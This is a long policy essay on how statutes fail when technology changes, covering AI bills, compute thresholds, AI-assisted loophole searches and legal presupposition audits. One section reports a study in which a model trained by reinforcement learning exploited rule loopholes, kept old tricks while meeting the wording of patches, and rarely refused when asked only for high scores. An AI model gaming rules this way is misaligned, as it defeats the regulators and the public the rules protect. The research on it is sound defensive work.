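Some of the variation in how long states take to repair a law seems to be due to luck. Realistic sexual deepfakes began spreading online in late 2017. Virginia amended its intimate-image law in 2019, while New Jersey didn't pass a deepfake law until 2025, although the technology and the kinds of victims were similar in both states. Virginia had an easier task because its older statute was worded more broadly.

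### A thousand bills a year

The number of AI bills in American states nearly doubled from 2024 to 2025, which suggests that states are repairing their laws quickly, but the number of new AI laws rose by less than half. MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation, counted 634 bills and 99 new laws in 2024, then 1,208 bills and 144 laws in 2025, in its *2025 State of State AI Policy*.

Engine counts more than 1,500 AI bills in 45 states in 2026 (*As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, 2026), but the number of laws passed may not have grown. Brennen (*Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, 2026) counted 109 by 1 July, down from 121 by the same date in 2025, and the number of states passing them fell from 39 to 29. Totals from different trackers are not comparable, since Brennen's centre at New York University counts 159 laws for all of 2025 and MultiState counts 144. California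 signed a batch of new laws in September, which will raise the final 2026 figure.

Brennen suspects that federal pressure discouraged some states. In December 2025 President Trump created a task force to challenge state AI laws, though it had filed no lawsuits by September 2026, according to MultiState's *Weekly Updates* (2026). An industry political fund called Leading the Future raised over $100 million but failed to defeat candidates who favoured regulation.

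Most of these laws do not restore an old law. By MultiState's count for 2025, 27 of the 144 required nothing of anyone and did things like set up study groups, and another 22 applied only to government. The largest group, 67, dealt with deepfakes. This fits the pattern in the older cases, since deepfakes have obvious victims and few people will defend the sexual ones. Political deepfakes are harder to regulate because satire uses the same tools. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that federal courts have blocked the election deepfake laws of California and Hawaii.

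A law passed quickly can also need repair. Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in 2024, to prevent discrimination by automated decision systems. It postponed the law, then replaced it in 2026 before it had taken effect. The replacement is narrower and applies from January 2027. Massachusetts could legislate in two days because a court had just explained exactly what was missing, whereas Colorado's lawmakers had to guess. A Tennessee bill is a worse guess. According to National Law Review, it would make knowingly training AI to "simulate a human being" a serious felony, which would cover nearly every chatbot on the market.

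### Blaming the machine

Several proposals aim to stop people from avoiding liability by blaming AI. In September 2026 Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic state representative in Kentucky, proposed a law confirming that AI is not a person and that using it to commit a crime does not shield anyone from criminal liability (James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*; Buczek (2026), in *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*). California's Civil Code already bars a similar excuse in civil suits.

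This would change little for someone who uses AI as a tool, because people are already responsible for what they do with their tools. Michael Smith's bots gave him no defence to fraud, and Air Canada lost under ordinary law when it tried to blame its chatbot.

The hard case is a defendant whose AI agent commits what would be a crime without anyone asking it to. As under the hacking statutes, the defence would be a lack of intent, and the Kentucky bill's declaration that AI is not a person doesn't establish intent. Unless the bill also specifies whose intent or carelessness is enough, it will block an argument that was already losing, but the lack-of-intent defence might still succeed.

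Other bills deal only with AI's legal status. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from being persons or spouses. A bill announced in Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* would exclude AI, software and all machines from the definition of "person". Both would confirm what courts already assume, and also that a statute forbidding a "person" to do something does not forbid an AI agent to do it. This increases the need for an attribution rule.

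### A threshold in computing power

California's 2025 law on advanced AI, Senate Bill 53, requires developers to report serious safety incidents, and requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Nobody can measure how dangerous a model will be before it is built, but a company knows how much computing it has bought, so the threshold was a sensible way to pick out the models that worried the legislature.

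The threshold presupposes that a dangerous model takes an enormous amount of computing to train. Dickinson and Frazier worry that such a number will cover too many models, but missing a dangerous one matters more for safety. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. If that continued for three years, about 4 × 10²⁴ operations could train a model as capable as one that needed 10²⁶ at the start. The newer model's developer would fall outside the law unless it had also trained a model above the threshold. A developer can also train a small model with little computing by using the answers of a large one.

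The drafters anticipated at least some of this. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes. It cannot make those changes itself, so each correction will need another bill.

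## Can AI find the weak points in statutes before people exploit them?

Legislators usually learn that a statute has a flaw after someone has benefited from it. Massachusetts rewrote its voyeurism law in two days, but only after Michael Robertson had won his case. Finding flaws earlier requires searching for them, and nobody has had time to do that for most laws.

Suppose one provision in a thousand hides a flaw worth £50,000 to whoever finds it. Checking a provision is then worth £50 on average. A lawyer who needs an hour and charges £300 would lose money on the search, while someone with a language model that does it for £1 would gain £49 each time. In general, searching pays when

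q × v > s

where q is the chance that a provision has a usable flaw, v is what the flaw is worth and s is the cost of checking. Expensive lawyers were a latent structural constraint on loophole-hunting. The constraint never worked well in tax law, where v can run into millions, but it protected a great many dull regulations.

Easier searching also helps ministries find flaws in statutes and fix them. But a ministry must first get an amendment passed, whereas someone who wants to exploit a flaw can start immediately.

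### Law as code

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, had been comparing law with software for years before models could do this work. *Hacking the Tax Code* treats loopholes as vulnerabilities, tax avoidance schemes as exploits, and the tax lawyers and accountants who go through every line as hackers. *New Book* defines a hack as something a system permits although its designers neither foresaw nor wanted it. David LaMacchia's free software exchange fits that definition well, but a tax break that a lobbyist gets written into a bill does not, because somebody wanted it. A 2021 essay and a 2022 book by Schneier discussed AI systems finding such hacks in the law. In *AIs Hacking the Law*, Schneier (2026) says this is still at an early stage but "definitely something that's coming".

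Scott Shapiro, a legal philosopher at Yale, thinks machines that take rules more seriously than the people who wrote them did can find the loopholes before lawyers do. He draws on the example of model checkers, which are software tools that work through the states a program can reach and report any that break a stated rule. In *Posting Through the Singularity*, Shapiro (2026) recalls that Microsoft began using one to catch faulty device drivers, which used to crash Windows, before it shipped them. *Continuing Legal Education Written Materials*, a summary of an interview with him, adds that he considers dual use inevitable because a system that can work out what a rule requires can also work out how to get round it.

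Microsoft could list what a device driver must never do, and the checker compared the driver's code with that list. Legislatures seldom supply such a list. The statute corresponds to the driver's code, and it is usually also the best statement of its own purpose. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025) makes the general point that a mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification, but not that the specification matches what people intended.

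*Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) describes Catala, a programming language for statutes that reports an error when two exceptions conflict or when no rule gives an answer. Translating the French rules on family benefits into Catala exposed a bug in the benefit agency's software, which had departed from what the legislature wanted. The method can also find contradictions and missing cases in a statute, but it cannot find a rule that is consistent and complete yet no longer does what anyone wanted.

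Somebody also has to translate the law into logic correctly. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) used a prototype to expose a loophole in one worked example, but found that this translation was the main bottleneck, because even the larger language models of the time did not do it well enough.

### Missing citations in Germany

The most direct evidence comes from searches of real law. Ringe and Folkerts (2026) used language models to look for flaws in the German legal system and report finding a substantial number that, as far as they know, nobody had recorded (*Legal exploits may emerge at scale*). They published only a selection they believed would do no serious harm.

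Ringe and Folkerts's case study concerns regulations, the detailed rules that the government makes under powers parliament has given it. The German constitution requires each regulation to cite the statutory provision that grants the power, and anything the cited provision does not cover is void. In July 2026, for example, the government made an expert council's working papers confidential. Ringe and Folkerts found that the government had cited the subsection next to the one that lets it regulate the council. If they are right, the confidentiality rule is void.

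Such slips can have large consequences. In 2020 the German transport ministry introduced tougher driving bans for speeding but left out one reference to the regulation's legal basis. The states stopped applying the new penalties within months, and a corrected version took effect only in November 2021.

Language models are well suited to finding flaws of this kind. The search takes patience more than insight, and anyone can check a result by looking up the subsection, so a false alarm wastes only a few minutes. Tax schemes are much harder to check. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) reports that a model identified an apparently novel scheme, and suggests that tax agencies could use models to fight abuse. Such a scheme works only if it survives a challenge from the tax authority.

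### Loopholes that outlast the patch

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model would get round rules without being asked to. They built 72 simulated rule systems. They based 32 on real rules with known loopholes, such as an American regulation on share trading, and removed the amendments that had later closed the loopholes. For another 20, they invented institutions and planted loopholes in them, and they made the last 20 by rewriting those institutions as fictional worlds.

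The main model the researchers tested, Qwen3-30B, is a medium-sized open model. It read the rules and the scoring system and wrote a plan, and a second model predicted the plan's outcome and scored it. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen to produce more plans like the high-scoring ones. Whenever a plan succeeded by exploiting a loophole, the system added a patch forbidding it, and later plans had to comply with every patch so far.

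The plans rediscovered 61% of the real loopholes, and 91% of the strategies matched one that an institution had closed. When prompted repeatedly with the growing list of patches but not adjusted, the same model found 43% of the loopholes.

These figures probably overstate the model's ability to find loopholes. The real loopholes had appeared in news reports and policy documents, so Qwen may have read about some of them during its original training. On the invented rule systems, it found about 52% of the loopholes, no better than simpler methods. The matching may also have been too lenient. A one-paragraph plan for buying airline tickets counted as matching nine of ten later amendments. However, human reviewers agreed with the automatic judge on 93 of 100 sampled pairs.

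The results on patching are more worrying. Liu and colleagues continued the experiment for 100 rounds in five of the rule systems. The best scores came early, but new loopholes kept appearing, and later plans often kept the old trick while satisfying the patch's wording. The patches tended to forbid superficial features of the last plan rather than the trick that made it work. Congress made much the same mistake when it defined an automatic dialler by its number generator. The experiment is mainly evidence against hasty patches, and a legislature that understood the trick might do better. Raising the penalties up to twentyfold delayed the first loophole but barely reduced the number found.

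Models often refused when the researchers asked them directly for loopholes, but almost never refused when asked to get a high score. A company that tells an AI agent to reduce its costs may therefore use a loophole that nobody there looked for. Liu and colleagues suggest that regulators use the same method to test a rule before it takes effect and have experts check whatever it finds.

### Planted flaws

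An earlier test, reported in *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025), gave much weaker results. The title comes from software, where a zero-day is a flaw that the maker has had no time to fix. The paper uses the term for an undiscovered flaw in the law that causes serious disruption as soon as somebody points it out, even without a lawsuit, and takes weeks or months to fix.

Volunteer lawyers took real statutes and spent three to ten hours on each, making small, plausible changes that broke something important. In one case they narrowed some definitions so that conduct most people would expect to be illegal fell outside the law. Six models then reviewed the altered texts as if working for Australia's parliamentary drafting office. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the planted flaw 10% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from zero given the margin of error of 13.5 points. The others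 scored between 2% and 7%.

The scores are a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026. The models tested date from the first half of 2025, and newer ones are far more capable. The scoring also gave no credit for finding a genuine flaw other than the planted one. Sadler and Sherburn write that the models did worse than one would expect of human experts, but they give no scores for lawyers on the same puzzles.

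Sadler and Sherburn's test was also harder than Liu and colleagues' in that the model had to find one particular fault without feedback. Liu and colleagues' model got a score after every attempt and could build on what worked. People who exploit real laws do get feedback from a tax office or a court, but it may take years.

### What judges absorb

A judge can reject a scheme that the words of a statute allow, whereas a computer runs whatever its code permits. In 1928 Evelyn Gregory set up a company, used it to pass some shares to herself at a lower rate of tax, and dissolved it within a week. She had followed the words of the tax statute on company reorganisations, but in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935) the Supreme Court made her pay the higher tax because the company had no business purpose. Ringe and Folkerts accept that courts deal with most exploits through interpretation.

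The comparison with software therefore makes the law look more fragile than it is. In their experiment, Liu and colleagues counted a plan as valid if it broke none of the written patches, but judges like those in *Gregory* might reject many such plans. Shapiro himself warns that forcing questions such as negligence or due process into formal logic would give a false appearance of precision.

But judges can fix weak points through interpretation much less in some areas of law than in others. In criminal law they resolve doubt in favour of the defendant, as in McBoyle's case. They also have little room with formal requirements, such as the German duty to cite a legal basis, which are meant to make the government comply exactly. Each interpretation also requires a lawsuit. Gregory's scheme needed a good lawyer and produced one case, but a model could give ten thousand taxpayers a different variation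 each, and the tax authority would have to decide which were worth fighting.

### Searching a whole code

Governments can run the same searches. The Legal Tech Group at the Technical University of Munich works with German ministries and has a project on using AI to help draft tax law. Elsewhere, officials have mostly used AI to clear out old rules.

In 2025 the San Francisco city attorney's office used STARA, a research tool from Stanford, to find every report that the city's code required officials to write. The office then proposed dropping or trimming more than a third of them. One covered newspaper racks that the city no longer had.

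Daniel Ho and colleagues at Stanford have measured how accurate such tools are. Every year, lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend about six months compiling the differences between the states' unemployment insurance laws. The researchers used this compilation as an answer key for yes-or-no questions. A standard system, in which a model searches the statutes and answers from what it finds, got 70% right. Tools from the legal publishers Westlaw and LexisNexis got 58% and 64%, and STARA got 83%. Many of STARA's apparent mistakes turned out to be provisions that the government's lawyers had missed, and correcting for these raised its score to 92%. The other tools would presumably also score somewhat higher after the same correction.

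One wrong answer in twelve is tolerable in a list that a lawyer will check, but not in a list of rules to repeal. In July 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that the Trump administration had built an AI tool to search some 200,000 federal regulations for those that no statute required, with the aim of scrapping half of the total. Housing department staff told the paper that the tool had made errors reading the law. A rule that no statute requires can still be useful, so even a perfectly accurate tool of this kind would not show which rules were out of date.

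### Wording and facts

A careful enough reader could find a loophole in a law's wording on the day the law passes. Presupposition failures usually arise later, when the facts change and the words no longer fit them. Nobody reading the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986, however carefully, would have objected to its requirement that an intruder act intentionally.

So far these tools have mostly found flaws in the wording. Ringe and Folkerts' models compared one text with another, and the lawyers in Sadler and Sherburn's study planted the flaws in the text. Liu and colleagues came closer to presuppositions, because their simulations include actions and their consequences as well as rules. Airline fares, for example, presuppose that a passenger who buys a ticket to a city means to go there, and a model can learn that this isn't always true. But the researchers decided in advance which actions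 were possible and what each would lead to. A simulation of copyright law built in 1980 would have assumed that every copy cost money to make, so a model could not have discovered a scheme like LaMacchia's bulletin board, however long it was trained.

The newspaper racks are a trivial case of a failed presupposition. The software found the duty to write the report, but someone also had to know that the racks were gone. A current model can draw on broad knowledge of the world, so an official could ask it which facts a statute depends on and whether they still hold, perhaps as part of a regular audit. None of these experiments tested how well a model would answer.

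Sadler and Sherburn's main example mixes both kinds. Since 1901 the Australian constitution has barred citizens of a foreign power from sitting in Parliament. In 2017 a barrister in Perth asked the New Zealand authorities about a senator who had been born there, and learned that he was still a New Zealand citizen. The senator resigned. Other members were in a similar position, including the deputy prime minister, whom the High Court disqualified. The disruption lasted about 18 months.

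The drafters wrote what they meant but presupposed that people know which countries they are citizens of. That assumption became less reliable as more Australians had parents from abroad and other countries changed their rules on who inherits citizenship. A model that read only the constitution would have found nothing wrong. If someone had also given it the foreign citizenship laws and the members' places of birth, it might have found the problem years earlier.

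## How can lawmakers find weak presuppositions before they fail?

Someone has to notice that a law depends on a fact before anyone can check whether the fact still holds. The history of wiretap law is a good case for studying whether people could have noticed in time, because judges, legislators and engineers left a record of what they expected.

### What people saw coming

In his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), Justice Brandeis made unusually specific predictions. He expected the government to find ways to reproduce private papers in court "without removing papers from secret drawers" and to show juries what happened inside people's homes. The Jewish Journal calls his words prophetic, and for the most part they were. Investigators later obtained 27,000 of Steven Warshak's emails without removing any papers, and the FBI filmed the FALN's bomb-makers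 in their safe house. Brandeis also thought that advances in the "psychic and related sciences" might expose people's unspoken thoughts, but that prediction has been less accurate.

In his 1928 dissent in Olmstead v. United States, Justice Louis Brandeis noticed how much the majority's rule depended on physical entry, though he named no future device that would test it. According to the National Constitution Center, he wanted the Court to protect at least as much privacy as people had at the founding.

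Congress had a more concrete warning before it passed Title III in 1968. In *Berger v. New York* (1967), the Supreme Court described the available eavesdropping equipment, including microphones in fountain pens and tie clasps. Nearly all of it was for listening, but one item was a mirror that could transmit pictures as well as voices for up to 300 feet. Some video equipment could therefore already be hidden, although Posner later supposed that Congress had ignored video because cameras were too bulky to hide. The Senate's report on the bill said that the bill did not cover other forms of surveillance, so the report's drafters knew that other forms existed.

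Computer text was public knowledge too. A House subcommittee held hearings on computers and privacy in 1966. In 1967 Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the research institute RAND, warned that somebody could tap the lines between a shared computer and its users. Seidlitz's case exposed that gap eleven years later. Apparently nobody had connected what the engineers knew about the lines with what the lawyers knew about the word "aural".

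In 1985 the Office of Technology Assessment, which researched technical questions for Congress, listed five points at which an outsider could get hold of an email, including the recipient's mailbox and the provider's own files. The drafters of the 1986 Act therefore knew that messages would sit in storage, but they did not foresee that storage would become almost free. The price of disk space had already been falling for thirty years. Anyone who had asked why people deleted their old mail could have seen that the habit depended on storage being expensive, without having to predict a service like Gmail.

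### Planning around assumptions

Armies have similar trouble with their plans. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe a method that RAND developed for the US Army. Planners had been projecting current trends into a single most likely future, which became hard to do when the Soviet Union collapsed. The RAND method starts from an existing plan and asks what has to be true for it to work. Dewar, in a later book also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, illustrates the steps with a romantic dinner on a restaurant's patio:

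1. List the assumptions, including the unstated ones. The planner assumes that the other person is free and likes seafood, and that it won't rain.
2. Pick out the assumptions that would wreck the plan if they failed, and that could plausibly fail in the time available.
3. Choose signposts, which are events that warn of a failure, such as a forecast of rain.
4. Take shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold, such as reserving a table.
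5. Take hedging actions, which prepare for its failure, such as asking a neighbour whether you could borrow a car if yours breaks down.

Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions behind a draft of the Army's future doctrine, 15 stated and eight implicit. One stated assumption was that the Army would fight alongside other nations' forces, but little in the plan would change if it fought alone. One implicit assumption was that American long-range weapons would work well enough to matter, and the plan would not work without it. Dewar and colleagues think that implicit assumptions are the hardest to find and the most likely to be worth finding. This matches the failures in law, where legislators argue about the facts they have written down and forget the unstated ones.

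Some assumptions stay unstated for political reasons. The Army's documents, for example, did not mention the assumption that a separate Army would still exist in 15 years. Legislators have such reasons too, since a minister who writes down that a bill depends on officials reading every file gives the opposition something to question. It therefore helps that RAND has planners list everything that could go wrong and leaves leaders to decide what to do about it.

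There is little evidence that the method works. Dewar and colleagues concede that nobody can prove a planning method's worth in the short term, so they ask instead whether planners find it useful. Dewar describes a manufacturer whose plans in late 2000 assumed that the boom would continue. The company agreed to consider a downturn, but the downturn arrived before it had finished. RAND has since used the method in public policy, for instance in Lempert, Trujillo and colleagues' *Comparing Alternative U.S. Counterterrorism Strategies*, but nobody seems to have compared planners who used it with planners who did not.

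### An audit of the Consumer Protection Act 1987

A statute is a kind of plan, so the same steps apply with small changes. For each element, an auditor can ask who acts, what must exist, and what it costs. The auditor also needs a time limit, because any assumption can fail given enough time. Ten to twenty years, which is how long the drafters of the 1986 Act expected theirs to last, seems sensible.

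Part I of Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes the producer of a defective product pay for the injuries and damage it causes, even if nobody was careless. Suppose a woman with diabetes controls her insulin pump with an AI app downloaded from another company. One night in the third year, the company updates the app, and in the morning the app gives her a dose that puts her in hospital. If a spring in the pump had failed, she could claim without proving carelessness. Her claim over the app is much less certain, for the reasons given in the table.

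| What the Act requires | Question | What it takes for granted | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| a "product", meaning goods or electricity | what must exist? | only objects, and the current that runs them, hurt people | software that arrives by download |
| a producer, or a business that imports the product to supply it | who acts? | some business in Britain stands between a foreign factory and the customer | customers who order directly from abroad |
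| a defect that was there when the producer supplied the product | what must exist? | producers lose control of a product when they sell it | updates |
| a claim within ten years of supply | what must exist? | a product has one date of supply | updates |
| proof of the defect by the victim | what does it cost? | an expert can examine the broken object fairly cheaply | models that even their makers cannot fully explain |
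| property damage of more than £275 | what does it cost? | a bad defect does somebody serious damage | an update that spoils £100 of food in each of a million fridges |

The assumption about goods matters most, because without a product there is no claim. The drafters included electricity, so they had considered intangible things. But in a 1996 case about a council's faulty poll tax software, an English appeal judge suggested that a program on a disk counts as goods but the program alone does not. That case concerned contracts, but a court might well say the same about the 1987 Act. The assumption about losing control matters nearly as much. The app company could argue that its product was safe when the woman downloaded it, and she would have to persuade a judge that each update was a new supply.

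The requirement of proof has failed because showing why a product went wrong now costs more. This is unusual, since most of the costs that matter in this subject have fallen. The woman still has her legal right but may be unable to afford to use it.

A regulator could use injury reports as signposts by counting those that involve downloaded or updated software. Court judgments would make a poor signpost, since there are few reported cases under the Act. As a shaping action, the government could require makers to keep every version of their software, so that an expert can still examine the one that did the harm. The hedge is to have an amendment ready, which might read:

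> "Product" means any goods, electricity or software, however it reaches the user. A producer who alters a product after supplying it, in a way that could affect its safety, supplies it again at that moment.

The second sentence fixes three rules at once, because the Act uses the time of supply to decide whether the defect was there, what the producer could have known about it and when the ten years start. The phrase about safety means that correcting a spelling mistake does not restart the ten years. But this wording does nothing about a company that knows of a dangerous flaw, could fix it remotely and does not. It would give makers a small reason not to update old products, so Parliament would also have to hold them responsible for safety updates they failed to send.

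The Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, opened a consultation on the Act on 8 October 2026. Its *Product liability* lists provisional proposals that would cover software and AI systems, treat a download as a supply, restart the ten-year period after a substantial modification, and let judges presume a defect when proof is exceptionally difficult. The proposals also address online marketplaces, psychiatric harm, lost data and the design of social media platforms. The £275 floor is not on the list of key proposals, although the EU dropped its equivalent in 2024, when it replaced the directive behind the Act. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the new directive into national law, according to Arnold & Porter's *Is change on the horizon for the UK product liability regime*.

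Auditing a law for weak presuppositions is easy once they have failed, but the question of whether the old Product Liability Directive covered software came up almost at once. In 1988, a member of the European Parliament put it to the European Commission, which answered that the directive did cover software. Lawmakers did not write that answer into the directive's text for another 36 years.

### The trouble with forecasts

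Dickinson's elevator statutes are a warning against legislating on a guess about technology, but an audit by the RAND method does not need a forecast. Dewar and colleagues ask only for changes that are plausible within the time limit, and they stress that these are not predictions. An auditor in 1987 did not have to foresee apps to write "we assume that the maker cannot change the product after selling it" and then ask whether the Act would still make sense if that were false. The audit describes the law as it stands, so its author can get it right while being wrong about the future, as Brandeis was about psychic science.

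The objection applies more strongly to choosing among the assumptions. Dewar and colleagues say a list of 2,000 is clearly too long, so somebody has to judge which assumptions could plausibly fail, and experts can be bad at this. They give the example of Swiss watchmakers, who made the first digital watch, dismissed it as a curiosity, and lost much of their market to Japan.

An unnecessary line in an audit wastes a few minutes, but an unnecessary amendment can burden people for decades. Lawmakers therefore have good reason to include many presuppositions in an audit but propose few amendments, and to rely on signposts where the evidence is weak.

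### Broad words and narrow ones

Drafters who want their wording to last usually make it technology-neutral, describing functions or harms rather than naming a device or medium. In the robocall Act, for example, "artificial" has held up better than "random or sequential number generator". Neutral wording is also fairer, because a company that sells its program on a disk should not have greater duties to its customers than one that offers a download.

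Neutrality is more contentious in surveillance law. Under the third-party doctrine, people lose Fourth Amendment protection for what they hand to a company. Orin Kerr has defended the doctrine partly because it is neutral. The Cato Institute's *Kerr Defends Third Party Doctrine*, whose author disagrees with him, summarises his argument that the doctrine prevents criminals from using new technology to upset the old balance between security and privacy. But people now hand far more to companies than they did when the Court adopted the doctrine, so the same neutral rule exposes much more of their lives.

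Anyone who wants to preserve an old balance also has to say which year it comes from. The blog Unenumerated (2005) criticises governments for tending to pick the high point of surveillance, when telephone exchanges were centralised and a wiretap required only splicing a copper cable. A baseline of 1791 would give the police much less surveillance power.

Paul Ohm, who proposed the "OpenAI employee" substitution at the Senate hearing, argued against neutrality in a 2010 article, *The Argument Against Technology Neutral Surveillance Laws*. He argued that a law tied to a particular technology goes out of date with it, so the legislature has to reconsider the question, whereas a neutral law covers new technology without a vote. For example, in 1986 Congress let police use a pen register, which records the numbers a telephone dials, if a government lawyer certified that the numbers were relevant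 to an investigation. In 2001 the USA PATRIOT Act reworded the law to cover "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information", so the same weak test applied to records of whom people emailed. Congress voted on that change in a hurry, and it did not have to vote again when the new wording turned out to cover later technologies.

The robocall Act is evidence against Ohm's argument. Its dialling clause named a device, the device went out of use, and five years after *Duguid* Congress has not revisited the question. Ohm assumes that somebody will push for a repair, but that depends on who loses when the old law lapses. Police and prosecutors are good at getting Congress to act, as the time taken to repair earlier failures suggests, but people who receive unwanted texts are not. So it makes sense to write powers narrowly and protections broadly. If a narrow power becomes useless, the officials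 who want it back will ask for it in public. Crimes are an exception to broad drafting, because a broadly worded offence also gives officials more power.

### Rules about who answers, and who defines

Neutral wording does not help when the false presupposition concerns the actor, as in hacking law. The Law Commission's discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025) gives an example under section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012, which makes it a crime to mislead investors by knowingly or recklessly making a false statement. A company lets an AI system handle all its messages to investors, and the system learns that false statements sell better. No employee reads the messages, so nobody knows they are false. To prove recklessness, a prosecutor would have to show that the company was aware of the risk and took it unreasonably, which could be difficult if the system had done well in testing.

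An attribution rule could close this gap, and Britain already has a suitable model. Under an offence in force since September 2025, a large organisation is guilty if an employee or other associate commits certain frauds for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent them. The associate must be a person, so the offence rests on the same presupposition. If Parliament extended it to automated systems acting for the organisation, the trial would depend on the organisation's precautions, and nobody would have to show that the software had a guilty mind.

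Legislators can also let someone else update a definition. The Consumer Protection Act originally exempted farm produce that had not gone through an industrial process. After mad cow disease made this exemption look unwise, the EU removed it from its directive, and in 2000 British ministers removed it from the Act by order, without a new statute. That was quick and sensible, though the power was tied to changes in European law, which no longer bind Britain. But Parliament can usually only accept or reject such an order, not amend it, and a minister who can widen a definition can also narrow it to please an industry. California's law on advanced AI avoids that risk by letting officials recommend new definitions but not adopt them, which gives up most of the speed.

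### Clauses that force a second look

Skladany's *Adaptive AI Laws* proposes that legislators pass rules now that take effect only if certain things happen, such as higher unemployment benefits if job losses mount, or tighter limits on training data once models reach a set benchmark. This would spare legislatures from acting in a crisis and let companies know what to expect. But these triggers have presuppositions of their own. Unemployment can rise because of a recession unrelated to AI, and a benchmark can stop measuring what it used to, as a computing threshold can.

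A more modest approach is to require a review after some years. The record of such clauses is mixed:

- Canada's private-sector privacy law of 2000 tells Parliament to review it every five years. The first review took place in 2006 and 2007. The next was due in 2011, and a committee did not take it up until 2017.
- Since 1980 American agencies have had to review rules that weigh heavily on small businesses within ten years. In the 1990s Congress's auditors found that agencies carried out few of these reviews and disagreed about which rules needed one.
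- An American law of 1998 forbids people to break the digital locks on copyrighted works, and lets the Librarian of Congress grant exemptions that last three years. The Librarian has completed nine rounds since 2000, one of them late.
- Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act an expiry date at the end of 2005. It debated them, made 14 permanent and extended the other two.
- Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 required a report from the Home Secretary after about five and a half years. The report appeared in February 2023, and Parliament amended the Act in 2024.

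Reviews seem to happen when missing the date would hurt someone, though these are five well-known cases and not a representative sample. The Librarian's exemptions expire unless someone renews them, so the people who rely on them take part every time. When Canada's Parliament forgot its review, nothing happened to anyone. The British review produced a repair, but part of it was a change the intelligence agencies wanted, which made it easier for them to keep large datasets in which people have little expectation of privacy. Expiry dates also put useful laws at risk. If a wiretap statute lapsed during an election campaign, people would lose its protection and the police would lose the powers it gives them.

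### The German duty to correct

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court goes further and treats monitoring the facts as the legislature's duty. In 1963 it held that the country's constituencies had become unconstitutional because the population had shifted while the boundaries stayed the same. In 1978 it allowed a new type of nuclear reactor at Kalkar, but said that the legislature might have to reconsider its decision if unforeseen developments undermined the basis for it. German lawyers call this the duty to correct, and it comes with a duty to monitor whether a law's factual forecasts are coming true.

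In 2005 the court applied the idea to surveillance. Police had attached a GPS receiver to a car used by suspected bombers, under a clause that allowed "special technical means" of observation. The court accepted that the clause was clear enough to cover GPS, but added that because information technology changes so fast, the legislature must watch developments and make new rules if necessary. This seems better than either striking down a broad police power or letting it grow, though it only works if somebody enforces the duty.

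The court has been reluctant to do so. In 1981 it ruled on a complaint by people living near Düsseldorf airport that jets had made the noise rules inadequate. It accepted that the legislature had a duty to correct outdated law but found no evident breach. Parliament did not overhaul the 1971 law on aircraft noise until 2007. The duty is easiest to enforce when the relevant fact is a number, as with constituencies.

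American courts have a cruder version. In a 1924 case about wartime rent control in Washington, Holmes wrote that a law resting on an emergency "may cease to operate if the emergency ceases or the facts change". This lets a judge end a law when the facts it rests on no longer hold, but it doesn't oblige anyone to write a better one, so it cannot fill a gap in the law.

### What official bodies have done

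Britain has had a body with a similar duty since 1965, when Parliament told the Law Commission to keep all the law under review. In practice it takes on a limited number of subjects. Its *14th Programme of Law Reform* (2025) contains ten new projects, alongside 17 already under way, and suggestions from the public helped to shape it. Such suggestions are useful for finding laws that people already complain about, but collecting them is not the same as auditing the law.

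The Law Commission's 2025 paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Law* makes no proposals, but is meant as a step towards identifying the areas most in need of reform. The Law Commission goes through features of AI, such as autonomy and opacity, and considers which legal requirements they strain. In one example, a well-tested cleaning robot injures a baby for reasons that nobody can discover. The Law Commission points out that if the robot's makers took every reasonable precaution, nobody would be liable in negligence. It sensibly adds that the law already leaves some harms without compensation, so lawmakers need to decide whether each gap matters. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 might give the baby's parents a better claim, since a robot is certainly goods.

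The paper ends by raising the possibility of giving AI systems legal personality. Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* reports that the commission does not think current systems clearly warrant it. An attribution rule seems simpler for now, because a robot with legal personality but no money could not pay the baby's parents.

Two projects in the new programme came out of such worries. One is the review of product liability. Its terms of reference, the Law Commission's *Product Liability* (2025), call the 1987 Act "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. The other concerns automated decisions by government. Here the commission explicitly states the presupposition that public law developed to hold human officials accountable, and says it is not settled whether a department may lawfully use an automated system to carry out a statutory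 duty. New Zealand's justice minister asked that country's commission for a similar review in April 2026 (New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026)). The Public Law Project's *Public law litigation in the automated state* mentions a register that had recorded 55 algorithmic tools in public administration by 2025, which gives British lawmakers a rough guide to where to look.

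The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers, has tried to show that less needs changing. It drafted a statement of how existing private law applies to harm caused by AI and consulted on it until February 2026, according to SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms*. Such a statement is a useful counterpart to an audit, because auditors looking for weak points tend to find them.

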